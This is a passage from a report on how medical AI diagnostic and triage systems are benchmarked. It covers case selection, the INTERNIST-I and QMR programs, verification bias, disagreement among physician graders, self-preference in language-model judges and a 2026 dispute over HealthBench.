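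Rutjes and colleagues looked at 487 other studies. In the five that compared severe cases with healthy people, the exaggeration factor was 4.9, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 37. Those five studies covered two tests. The exaggeration was severe for a laboratory test for certain bacterial infections and much smaller for a questionnaire about drinking. The factor in the worked example is 3.9, so its invented figures are at least realistic in size.

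*A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* later found consistent evidence that case-control design, prevalence and severity all affect results, generally with stronger effects on sensitivity than on specificity. But in a review of 23 meta-analyses that Usher-Smith and colleagues cite, accuracy varied significantly with prevalence in only about one in three. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, which pooled studies of software that looks for dying bone in the hip, reported results in the opposite direction. Sensitivity was 89% in the eight studies with healthy controls and 95% in the four whose controls had other diseases, and specificity was also slightly higher in those four. The two groups of studies tested different software on different images, which may well explain the gap. Because the effect varies between studies,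 subtracting a standard amount from an exam score won't correct it.

### What exam questions leave out

An exam resembles a case-control study in that its writers choose the cases. Nearly every patient they choose has a named disease, because each question must have a correct answer. The MedQA question about the man back from Cancun, for example, has no option for a minor irritation that will clear up by itself.

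Many of the people who consult a real assistant have a cold, a pulled muscle or an upset stomach, and will recover whatever they do. These self-limiting conditions are rare in exams because a question whose answer is "wait a few days" tests little of a candidate's knowledge. An assistant that always names a disease therefore loses almost no marks, but in real use it would send healthy people for tests they don't need. Specificity is measured on people who don't have the disease, so a score on these exam questions doesn't estimate it.

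Exam writers also avoid ambiguous cases. If three experts can't agree on the answer to a question, the writers will probably drop it. This makes sense for grading students, but it removes borderline patients, which in Newman and Kohn's scheme inflates both sensitivity and specificity.

The exam's cases may also leave out whole groups of patients. Accuracy can differ a lot between groups, even for the same disease. Usher-Smith and colleagues report that a positive exercise test multiplied the odds of coronary artery disease by 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but by only 3.8 in people with higher pressure. For an assistant, the relevant groups might be pregnant women, people over 85 with several diseases at once, or people writing in a second language.

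Reweighting can't correct for a group of patients missing from the exam, because there are no results for that group to weight. Suppose an assistant scores 95% on the exam and a tenth of its users belong to such a group. Even if the 95% holds for everyone else, the assistant's accuracy across all users could be anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%.

### When the exam is harder than practice

This report has argued so far that exams are too easy, but they also contain many more rare diseases than a clinic does. MedQA, for example, includes an inherited disease of the motor nerves that most family doctors will seldom see. The developers of INTERNIST-I, a diagnostic program from the 1970s, likewise tested it on published diagnostic puzzles. If an assistant answers 97% of ordinary cases and 80% of rare puzzles correctly, it will score 90.2% on an exam in which 40% of the cases are puzzles, but it would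 be right 96.8% of the time in a clinic where only 1% are.

Diagnostic research has the same problem. Rutjes and colleagues note that studies underestimate a test's accuracy when they leave out the clear-cut cases. They also found that the diagnostic odds ratio was half as high when researchers selected patients because a doctor had referred them for the test rather than because of their symptoms. One possible reason is that doctors don't refer patients who are obviously ill or obviously well.

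An exam may therefore understate how well an assistant handles everyday complaints while overstating how well it recognises emergencies that have barely begun. The first error might be larger for the average user, but the second probably matters more for safety, since a missed emergency can kill, while most people with a cold recover even after bad advice. A single total score doesn't show how large either error is.

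Case difficulty can also skew comparisons with doctors, but only if the cases are harder for one side than the other. Newman and Kohn discuss a contest in which computer programs and pathologists looked for breast cancer in 129 slides of lymph nodes. They were scored on the chance of ranking a slide with cancer above one without it. The best program reached 0.994, while 11 pathologists who had been told to finish in about two hours averaged 0.810. Newman and Kohn argue that the slides' difficulty would have overturned this result only if they were hard for humans and easy for programs, not if they were merely too easy or too hard overall. This was unlikely, because one pathologist who spent 30 hours on the slides reached 0.966.

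A doctor may see a rare disease once in a career, while a language model has been trained on dozens of descriptions of it. When a model outscores human experts on MedQA, some of the difference may come from questions that test breadth of reading. With ordinary patients, the model's lead could be smaller, or the doctor could do better.

### What to ask of a benchmark

A reader first needs to know the sampling frame, which is the list of people or consultations from which the cases came. For example, a reader can compare "all consultations with the assistant in March" with next month's users. "Questions written by experts" is not a sampling frame, because nobody can say which patients the experts had in mind or left out. Lijmer and colleagues found that studies that didn't describe their patients also overstated accuracy by a factor of 1.4.

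NOHARM does better than most benchmarks here because its cases come from real consultations. But it includes the same number of cases from each specialty, regardless of how often doctors consulted that specialty, and none of its questions came directly from patients. It is therefore a poor guide to what patients might ask an assistant.

A good sampling frame helps only if the researchers don't then hand-pick cases from it. The usual safeguard is to take consecutive cases, meaning everyone who qualifies during a set period. In Rutjes and colleagues' data, studies that didn't do this reported diagnostic odds ratios 1.5 times as high as those that did, perhaps because the investigators left out the more complicated patients.

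A benchmark built from consecutive cases has to be large when emergencies are rare. In the clinic of the worked example, it would need 100,000 consultations to include 2,000 emergencies. A smaller benchmark could keep all 2,000 emergencies and a random one in twenty of the other consultations, which makes 6,900 cases in total. Counting each of those non-emergencies twenty times in the results preserves the true mix of mild and severe cases, although someone still has to establish which of the 100,000 consultations were emergencies.

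Finally, a benchmark should give its results by severity. Under STARD, the reporting standard for studies of diagnostic accuracy, researchers should describe how severe the disease was among their participants. If a company published the 98% for florid emergencies and the 70% for early ones, rather than only the overall 92.4%, a clinic could use its own proportions of each to calculate the 75.6%.

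Readers also need to know how many cases are behind each figure. The headlines about under-triage by ChatGPT Health were based on four emergency vignettes. Even a larger benchmark may have few cases in the group that matters most. Suppose the 70% for early emergencies came from 14 correct answers out of 20. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 86%, and the assistant's sensitivity in the clinic could be anywhere between 58% and 88%.

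## How cases were chosen for INTERNIST-I and its successors

The diagnostic program INTERNIST-I got 58% of the diagnoses right in its first systematic test, which its developers published in 1982. Before the test, they removed every case that involved a major disease the program didn't know. Because they reported how many cases they removed and why, a reader can estimate how the program would have done with those cases included.

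### How the program worked

A team at the University of Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-I in the 1970s to cover all of internal medicine. Jack Myers, a renowned diagnostician, talked through dozens of cases while the computer scientist Harry Pople turned his reasoning into a program. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers recalls choosing cases from hospital conferences because the cases were detailed and their correct diagnoses were known.

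Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe the result of 15 person-years of work. The program held profiles of over 500 diseases. Each profile listed the symptoms, signs and laboratory results that can occur in the disease, from a vocabulary of about 3,550 findings. Three ratings determined how much a finding counted:

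- evoking strength: how strongly the finding suggests this disease
- frequency: how often people with the disease have the finding
- import: how much the finding needs an explanation in any patient

The program converted the ratings into points for or against each disease:

| Rating | Evoking strength, if the patient has the finding | Frequency, if the patient lacks the finding | Import, if the patient has a finding that isn't in the profile |
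|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | n/a | n/a |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a patient has a history of alcoholism, a tender upper right abdomen, jaundice and a fever. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, these have evoking strengths of 2, 2, 1 and 0, so the disease scores 10 + 10 + 4 + 1 = 25 points. But the patient has a good appetite, and most people with alcoholic hepatitis lose theirs (a frequency of 4), so the program subtracts 15 points. The patient also has a massively enlarged spleen, which has an import of 5 and isn't in the profile, so the program subtracts another 40 points, for a total of −30.

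The program settled on a diagnosis only if it had no competitors or led the nearest one by at least 90 points. Two diseases were competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. When no disease was far enough ahead, the program prompted the user for more findings, and when it had no useful questions left, it gave a ranked list. After settling on a disease, it set aside the findings that disease explained and started again on the rest, so it could diagnose several diseases in one patient.

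### The 1982 test

The test cases for INTERNIST-I came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes case conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital. At these conferences, a doctor reasons through a difficult case before a pathologist gives the diagnosis. Miller and colleagues used cases from 1969 because the program had never analysed any of the journal's cases from that year, and they left its knowledge unchanged during the test. Developers of language models face the same problem when a model may have seen the exam questions in training.

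The team read the final diagnoses of 42 cases and kept the 19 in which the program had a profile for every major disease. Those cases contained 43 major diagnoses. The team counted an answer as right if the program named the disease definitely or put it at the top of an unresolved list.

| | INTERNIST-I | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
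| Right, top of a list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| **All right answers, out of 43** | **25 (58%)** | **28 (65%)** | **35 (81%)** |
| Wrong, definite | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong, top of a list | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| **All wrong answers** | **11** | **13** | **13** |

The program missed 18 diagnoses and had lower sensitivity than the doctors, but when it named a disease, it was right about as often as they were. Of its 36 answers, 25 were right (69%), compared with 28 of 41 for the hospital clinicians (68%) and 35 of 48 for the discussants (73%).

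The clinicians, the discussant or both also missed 11 of the 18 diagnoses that the program missed. One of the less excusable errors came in a case where something was pressing on the patient's stomach. The program couldn't reason about anatomy, so it couldn't determine whether the pancreas or the liver was causing the pressure, and it diagnosed liver cancer in a patient who had an inflamed pancreas.

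### Correcting for the missing diseases

Miller and colleagues dropped 23 of the 42 cases because the program had no profile for the diagnosis and so could never reach it. They didn't think such cases would be a fair test, which is reasonable if the aim is to study how well the program reasons. But they could exclude these cases only because they already knew the final diagnoses. A doctor with a puzzling patient doesn't know whether the program has a profile for the disease.

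The team estimated that the program covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. It would get all the others wrong, so its expected score on unfiltered diagnoses is:

**Share right = share covered × share right among those covered**

With 70% coverage this is 0.70 × 58%, or 41%, and with 75% it is 44%.

The calculation assumes that the program would diagnose covered diseases as well in the dropped cases as it did in the kept ones. This has some support, since Miller and colleagues say the excluded diagnoses were neither rarer nor more complex than the others. But their rule favoured patients with few diseases. At 75% coverage, a patient with one major disease has a 75% chance of staying in the test, while a patient with four has a 32% chance. A disease without a profile can also distort the program's other diagnoses, because its findings count against every diagnosis that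 doesn't explain them, which helps any wrong diagnosis that lists them. The true figure could therefore be lower than 41%.

The small number of cases adds uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for 25 out of 43 runs from about 43% to 72%, even if one treats diagnoses in the same patient as independent. After the correction, the range is roughly 30% to 54%.

The doctors' scores don't need this correction, because a doctor can name any disease. If the hospital clinicians did as well on the dropped cases as on the others, their lead over the program would grow from 7 percentage points to between 21 and 24.

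Even after correcting for coverage, the cases were not typical of ordinary patients. A hospital and a journal had chosen them because they were puzzling, and doctors had already examined the patients and ordered the tests. The difficulty of the cases probably lowered the program's score and the full information probably raised it, but the 1982 results don't show which effect was larger.

The INTERNIST-I paper didn't present the score as evidence that the program was ready for patients. It said that case conferences "should not be used for such a purpose", and that the program was still too unreliable for clinical work. It called for a prospective trial comparing the program with clinicians on accuracy, cost-effectiveness and danger to the patient.

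### From oracle to reference tool

INTERNIST-I was also impractical. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that only people with an account on a research computer at Stanford could run the program themselves, and that one case took a doctor 60 to 90 minutes. Doctors spent much of that time translating the patient's story into the exact terms the program required, such as "ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT".

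A deeper problem was that the program took over the entire diagnosis. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that early developers' use of this overambitious model was one reason such systems hadn't gained wide acceptance. According to Miller, the team had realised that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult. They more often need help with a particular question than a complete answer.

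INTERNIST-I's successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), kept the disease profiles but ran on a personal computer. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* called the new approach "much more interactive and user-controlled". A doctor could look up the common findings of a rare disease, ask which findings contradicted a suspected diagnosis, or enter a few findings and get suggestions within seconds. For example, entering fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count produced a ranked list of 135 possibilities, with a slow bacterial infection of the heart at the top.

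The 1982 score measures what the program concludes by itself. That is the wrong thing to measure if a doctor uses the program this way, because the doctor decides what to enter and which of the 135 suggestions to take seriously.

In a study reported in 1989, the QMR team tried the program on current patients through a consultation service for trainee doctors at a university hospital. Over eight weeks, they identified 31 cases that met their entry criteria and compared the trainees' lists of possible diagnoses before and after the consultation. QMR added a diagnosis to the list in 14 cases, changed the order in another 7 and led the trainees to rule out a diagnosis in 8. The trainees said they would order an extra laboratory test in 10 cases and drop a test in one case. They rated the consultation helpful for managing the patient in 81% of cases.

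These results concern real patients, but they measure changes in the doctors' thinking and plans. An added diagnosis might have been the right one or a distraction that led to a needless test. The service was also slow, taking up to 240 minutes per case in one report of 20 cases, according to *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016), a review of 36 articles on such programs.

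### Tests on cases that others chose

In 1994, Eta Berner and colleagues published a test of four programs then on sale: Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 real patients who had been hard to diagnose. The researchers entered each case using the vocabulary each program's developers supplied, and compared the program's list of diagnoses with the true diagnosis and with the experts' list of reasonable possibilities.

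The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on the list in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. This scoring is generous because the lists could be long. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* reports that the correct diagnosis was among the first five or ten suggestions in only about 35% to 45% of cases.

On average, the experts considered only 19% to 37% of the suggestions reasonable. *A Learning Health Care System* argues that a doctor who investigated them all would expose patients to undue risk. Yet each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had overlooked but thought relevant once they saw them. Kassirer (1994) gave the field a C in an editorial in the same issue of the journal, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*.

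These figures depend on which cases one counts. Riches and colleagues list 63 cases for this study rather than 105, and they report higher shares of relevant suggestions, from 21% to 46%.

All 105 cases were difficult by design, which is defensible for this kind of program. An experienced doctor wouldn't ask for help with a textbook case of lupus, so a test full of such cases would measure performance that nobody needs. The test cases should resemble the patients about whom doctors would consult the program. Difficult cases from experts' files may still differ from those patients, because experts can only write up cases that somebody eventually diagnosed.

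In a study of QMR included in Riches and colleagues' review, doctors at a Calgary teaching hospital came closer to a natural sample. They reviewed the records of 1,144 consecutive patients and selected the 154 whom the hospital had admitted to investigate a recent, undiagnosed illness and who later received a confirmed diagnosis. Two doctors, neither an expert user, independently entered into QMR what was known when each patient was referred.

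QMR listed the correct diagnosis among its first five suggestions for 40% of patients when one doctor entered the findings and for 36% when the other did. It ranked the correct diagnosis first in 23% of cases and included it somewhere on the list in 65%. One woman had an abscess near her ovary and fairly nonspecific symptoms, such as nausea, fever and abdominal pain. QMR produced more than 200 possibilities for her case and ranked the correct one 156th.

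The Calgary doctors contrasted their result with an earlier study of 27 case conferences from the *New England Journal*, in which QMR had put the correct diagnosis in its top five 93% of the time. They attributed their lower score to using only the information available at referral, whereas the earlier study had used all the information in the finished case. The choice of patients therefore can't explain the whole gap. The 93% would have badly misled anyone who wanted to know how QMR would do when a doctor first needs help.

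The Calgary study can also be used to check the coverage correction directly. QMR had a profile for the correct diagnosis in 137 of the 154 patients. If the doctors had excluded the other 17 patients, as the INTERNIST-I team did with its uncovered cases, their scores would have risen from 40% and 36% to 45% and 41%.

The effect was smaller here because QMR's coverage was better, at 89% of patients. It covered only 78% of the different diagnoses (57 of 73), since some of the diseases it covered occurred in several patients. INTERNIST-I's coverage of 70 to 75% was a share of diagnoses, so it may have covered a larger share of ordinary hospital patients. If it covered 89% of them, its corrected score would be 52% rather than 41 to 44%. The lower range is probably the better estimate for published puzzles, which include more rare diseases.

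Riches and colleagues found a particularly high risk of bias in how studies of diagnostic programs chose their cases, usually because the researchers hadn't picked them at random or had excluded some inappropriately. Across the pooled studies, the programs listed the correct diagnosis 70% of the time, but results from individual studies ranged from 25% to 98%. An average over such different sets of cases is a poor guide to what a particular hospital should expect.

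### Doctors using the programs

Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, put the programs in the hands of 216 people at three academic medical centres that hadn't helped to develop them. A third were senior doctors, a third were trainees and a third were final-year medical students. Each worked through 9 of 36 difficult cases taken from real patients, first alone and then with either Iliad or QMR, and gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses both times. After the loss of one person's data, there were 1,935 pairs of lists:

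| | Correct diagnosis on second list | Correct diagnosis not on second list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on first list | 647 | 117 | 764 |
| Correct diagnosis not on first list | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
| Total | 879 | 1,056 | 1,935 |

The share of lists with the correct diagnosis rose from 39.5% to 45.4%, a net gain of 115 lists. For every two correct diagnoses that people added after using a program, they dropped about one they already had. The students improved the most, and QMR helped more than Iliad. The study had no control group, so part of the improvement may have come from thinking about the case a second time.

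The benefit could also depend on how difficult the cases were. People who started without the correct diagnosis gained it 19.8% of the time (232 of 1,171), and people who started with it lost it 15.3% of the time (117 of 764). Suppose these rates also held for easier cases, in which 80% of the first lists were correct. The programs would then add the correct diagnosis to 4.0% of all lists and remove it from 12.3%, leaving users worse off. Gains and losses would be equal if about 56% of the first lists were correct.

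The real loss on easy cases is probably smaller than this, because doctors who are sure of a diagnosis are less likely to abandon it. But the example shows that a benefit on difficult cases needn't carry over to routine use, even when doctors take part in the test.

In *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999) gave 108 doctors written cases from three sets of eight, grouped by how hard the cases were and how useful the program's information was likely to be. Riches and colleagues count this among three studies in which the programs found the correct diagnosis less often in complex cases, where doctors most needed help, than in easier ones.

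### Why good scores didn't lead to use

INTERNIST-I never entered routine care, so its record contains no evidence of how often such a program harms patients in the field. The record does help to explain why a good score didn't lead to use.

Fred Masarie, one of QMR's developers, left the university in 1990 to form a company that sold the program, and a Hearst Corporation subsidiary later bought the company. Sales eventually faltered, and by 2010 QMR was no longer available. Miller suspects the buyers received too little training. When the team demonstrated QMR to members of the American College of Physicians, even very capable doctors couldn't use it productively after an hour's lecture. They needed to sit down with an experienced user and work on problems that mattered to them.

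These programs failed, but not all computer-assisted diagnosis did. In *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Miller (1994) agreed that no single diagnostic system was widely used, but thought the usual complaint about this was misleading because many systems, some quite simple, had become common.

Miller still defends artificial cases as a first step, because they let developers find dangerous faults without exposing patients to them. But only testing a program in actual care, with safeguards, can show whether busy doctors have time for it and whether its advice is worth that time. Of the 36 articles that Riches and colleagues reviewed, only three described using a program in real time.

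## Check how the right answers were established

When the INTERNIST-I team scored their program, a pathologist had already given the true diagnosis in every case. The developer of a deployed triage assistant learns whether its advice was right only if the user later sees a doctor. Most people the assistant sends to hospital do see one, while most of those it reassures stay at home and never do. Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias.

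### Verification bias in a triage assistant

Kohn and colleagues give an extreme example from surgery, a study of 1,366 children who had all had their appendix removed. Surgeons seldom operate on a child without pain in the lower right abdomen, so the study left out nearly all the children who had neither the pain nor appendicitis. Among the children it included, the pain was 96% sensitive for appendicitis but only 5% specific, which would make the symptom useless for diagnosis if the same figures applied to children in general.

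Suppose that 10,000 people consult a triage assistant and 200 of them have an emergency. The assistant's true sensitivity is 70% and its true specificity is 90%. Doctors later check 90% of the people it sent to care, but only 10% of those it reassured:

| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to care | 140 | 980 | 1,120 |
| Sent to care and later checked | 126 | 882 | 1,008 |
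| Reassured | 60 | 8,820 | 8,880 |
| Reassured and later checked | 6 | 882 | 888 |

A company that counts only the checked users will find 132 emergencies, of which the assistant recognised 126, for an apparent sensitivity of 95.5%. It will also find 1,764 people without an emergency, half of whom the assistant reassured, for an apparent specificity of 50%. The assistant actually misses three in ten emergencies, but it appears to miss fewer than one in twenty because 54 of its 60 misses are never recorded.

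The predictive values are still correct. Among checked users, 12.5% of those sent to care had an emergency and 99.3% of those reassured did not, the same percentages as among all users. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, explains that this holds whenever the test result alone determines who gets checked, because each predictive value is calculated only among people with the same result.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

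In 1983, Begg and Greenes used this fact to recover the true sensitivity. Their method takes the share of emergencies among the checked users and applies it to everyone who received the same advice:

**Corrected sensitivity = (P₁ × N₁) ÷ (P₁ × N₁ + P₀ × N₀)**

N₁ is the number of people sent to care, and P₁ is the share of the checked people in that group who had an emergency. N₀ and P₀ are the same figures for people the assistant reassured. P₁ × N₁ is 12.5% of 1,120, or 140 emergencies, and P₀ × N₀ is 0.676% of 8,880, or 60 emergencies. The corrected sensitivity is 140 out of 200, which matches the true value of 70%. The same steps for people without an emergency give the true specificity of 90%.

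The correction can be large. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had an ultrasound scan of the heart under stress. Doctors confirmed or ruled out coronary artery disease in only 78 of them, who made up 62.5% of the patients with a positive scan and 6.9% of those with a negative one. The scan's sensitivity was 74% among those 78 patients but 24% after correction.

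The method assumes that people who got the same advice were equally likely to be checked later, whether or not they were ill. This is doubtful for the chest-pain patients. Doctors investigated 28 of the 407 people with negative scans. If they chose those 28 because they looked unwell, disease was probably rarer in the rest, which would make the true sensitivity higher than 24%.

It is even more doubtful for a triage assistant, because people who get worse seek help. If half of the 60 missed emergencies come back, while doctors still check only 10% of the other reassured users, the records will contain 30 emergencies among 912 checked users, or 3.3%. Applying that rate to all 8,880 people the assistant reassured gives 292 missed emergencies instead of 60, and the corrected sensitivity falls to 32%. The uncorrected figure, 81%, is closer to the truth.

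The error can also go the other way. Some people whose emergency was missed die at home or go to a hospital that doesn't share its records with the company. If only 2 of the 60 appear in the data, the corrected sensitivity is 87%.

The records alone can't show which of these situations applies. Alonzo describes a more cautious approach of calculating every result the unchecked people could have produced. In the original example, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 2% to 98%. That range is too wide to be useful, but it shows how much the 70% figure depends on the assumption.

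Even when the assumption holds, the estimate depends on very few cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example in which 40 people with a normal scan had a biopsy. The corrected sensitivity was 57% if five of them had the disease, 87% if one did, and 100% if none did. In the triage example, finding 3 missed emergencies instead of 6 among the 888 checked users would raise the estimate to 82%, and finding 10 would lower it to 58%.

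A developer can make the assumption true by contacting a random sample of reassured users, provided nearly all of them reply. Following up everyone, as in the trial of the diagnostic program Isabel, removes the need for a correction.

### Exams leave out unsettled cases

Verification bias distorts the records a company or hospital gathers after an assistant's release. It doesn't affect MedQA, because every question has a fixed answer regardless of what the model says. Exams have selection bias instead, because a case whose diagnosis was never settled can't become a question.

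In a hypothetical clinic, doctors reach a firm diagnosis in 700 of 1,000 patients. An assistant diagnoses 90% of these patients correctly, and would be correct for 60% of the other 300 if their diagnoses could be established. It would score 90% on an exam drawn from the clinic's firm diagnoses, but its accuracy across all patients would be 81%. The Calgary study of QMR had the same limit because it counted only patients who later received a confirmed diagnosis.

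Correcting for verification bias requires knowing how many people went unchecked. Exam writers rarely publish how many cases they passed over, so readers can't make even a rough correction.

### When the standard depends on the answer

Sometimes researchers do check everyone, but in different ways depending on the test result. This causes differential verification bias. Kohn and colleagues explain that the lung-scan study had this problem. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 55 had an angiogram, which found five clots. Doctors followed up the other 76 without an angiogram, and none developed signs of a clot. Some may have had small clots that dissolved on their own. If clots were as common in the 76 as in the 55, doctors missed about seven, and the share of reassuring scans that were right falls from 96% to 91%.

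The same effect could make a triage assistant look more accurate than it is. Two people might have mild appendicitis that will clear up without treatment. The assistant sends one to hospital, where a scan shows an inflamed appendix. It reassures the other, who reports feeling fine in a survey a week later. The assistant gave opposite advice for the same condition but is recorded as right both times. The effect reverses for an illness that becomes detectable only later. A doctor may find nothing in the person who went to hospital on the first day, while follow-up reveals the disease in the person who stayed at home, so the assistant seems wrong both times.

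Incorporation bias arises when a test's result helps determine the right answer. In one heart failure study that Kohn and colleagues discuss, two cardiologists made the final diagnosis after seeing each patient's chest X-ray. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was then the best clinical predictor of their diagnosis.

The same thing happens if a hospital compares an assistant's suggestions with the diagnoses of doctors who have read them. Suppose the doctors and the assistant would agree in 80% of cases if they worked separately. If the doctors adopt the assistant's suggestion in half of the remaining cases, measured accuracy rises to 90%, even if all those suggestions were wrong.

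NOHARM has a milder form of the problem. Physicians decided which actions were right, but the list of actions came from eight models, so a model loses no marks for leaving out an action that none of the eight proposed.

### When the experts disagree

A reference standard can also be wrong. Kohn and colleagues describe 212 patients with severe coughs, 27 of whom had whooping cough. A genetic test detected 10 of the 27, a sensitivity of 37%. The traditional standard, growing the bacteria in a laboratory, detected only 8, and the genetic test was positive in 5 of those. A study using the laboratory culture as its standard would therefore have put the genetic test's sensitivity at 62.5%. The two methods tended to miss the same patients, which made the genetic test look better than it was. If their errors had been unrelated, it would have looked worse.

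The answers used to grade medical assistants often come from a panel of doctors. If the panel is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, an assistant that is always right will score 90%, while one that always agrees with the panel, including when it is wrong, will score 100%. Assistants are likely to share some of the panel's mistakes, because language models learn medicine largely from what doctors have written.

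How often doctors disagree is therefore a useful warning. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements in which physicians decided whether a reply met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they split in 22.5% of cases overall and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. (Clinicians also disagree with the urgency labels on triage vignettes.)

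Replacing the harshest or most lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement, because differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements. Most of the rest was specific to the case. The odds of physicians disagreeing were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain. Benchmark writers could therefore reduce disagreement by supplying the missing details, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

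Disagreements on individual criteria add up to large differences in scores. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, and their scores for the same case differed by 23.5 percentage points on average. If both were equally reliable and made unrelated mistakes, each would be right about 86% of the time. Either physician would then wrongly fail a perfect assistant on about 14% of the criteria.

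The problem isn't limited to rubrics. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) asked ten physicians whether answers were correct. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, averaged 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Language models as judges

Many benchmarks use a language model to grade answers because doctors are expensive. HealthBench compared its judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians and found that it agreed with them about as often as physicians agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time. This supports the judge's average performance, but it could still favour particular products.

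*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favor their own answers. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. A model's own answer might deserve a high rank, so the researchers compared the rank the model gave it with the average rank it received from the other seven.

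All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. A scoring rubric didn't remove this bias, and telling the judges who had written each answer reduced it only slightly. In simulated consultations, the bias was about half as large.

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic self-preference in tests of three leading models on four tasks. Its judges scored each answer against a published rubric, which may leave less room for taste than ranking eight answers. Ansari and colleagues designed their study specifically to examine self-preference and used more judges, so the effect is probably real but not universal.

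Buckley and colleagues found that their AI judges disagreed. On a set of difficult diagnostic cases, Gemini gave the answers an average of 74%, the same as physicians, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. On another set, Claude gave the highest scores of the three. A judge that is reliable for one task may therefore not be reliable for another.

One study trained a smaller model as a judge, using doctors' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. On case conferences from the *New England Journal*, its agreement with physicians rose from 82% to 92%, the same rate at which physicians agreed with each other. But a judge trained this way learns to imitate a particular panel of doctors, including any mistakes they make.

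The scoring rules may also be too generous. When Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only about the first 40 words of each case conference, its list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one in 42% of cases, but it ranked the right one first in only 12%. A rule that gives credit for the right diagnosis anywhere in the top ten can reward a good guess made with hardly any information about the patient.

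### The dispute over HealthBench and specialist tools

These problems became a public quarrel in June 2026, when researchers at NYU Langone Health published their *Nature Medicine* comparison of general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate. The systems answered 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench tasks and 100 questions that NYU doctors had put to an internal version of GPT. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, reports these results:

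| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Doctors' questions (scale of 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | n/a | n/a | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Some of the gaps were small. Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions on MedQA, and the physicians' safety ratings on the doctors' questions did not differ statistically significantly. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* quotes the researchers as saying that the clinical tools are probably safe for routine use. The study was therefore weak evidence that either kind of system is more dangerous than the other.

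OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, arguing that the general models had already seen the benchmark questions and answers. Kucharski quotes the example the company gave to support its complaint about style in HealthBench, an answer that scored 20% worse for lacking a particular email header. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, the company also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its relevant interests.

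A panel of three AI models scored the benchmark answers in the study. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of UpToDate's owner, criticized the scoring, telling STAT News that the language models that score HealthBench "tend to reward family resemblance" (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*).

Before publication, the journal's reviewers had raised a similar concern about "an unavoidable epistemic circularity", because the benchmarks, the scoring and the tuning of the models all came from the same institutions and methods. The first version of the paper had used only MedQA and HealthBench. In response to the reviewers, the researchers added the 100 doctors' questions, which had never been public. Each answer was marked by three physicians from a group of twelve, who did not know which system had written it.

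Neither contamination nor a biased AI judge can explain the general models' lead on this added test, but the test has other weaknesses. The questions came from people who already used GPT, and the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that overall ratings would favour the more fluent and conversational models. UpToDate also objected that the study had no rigorous clinical reference standard, and this test did use the physicians' opinion of each answer as its standard.

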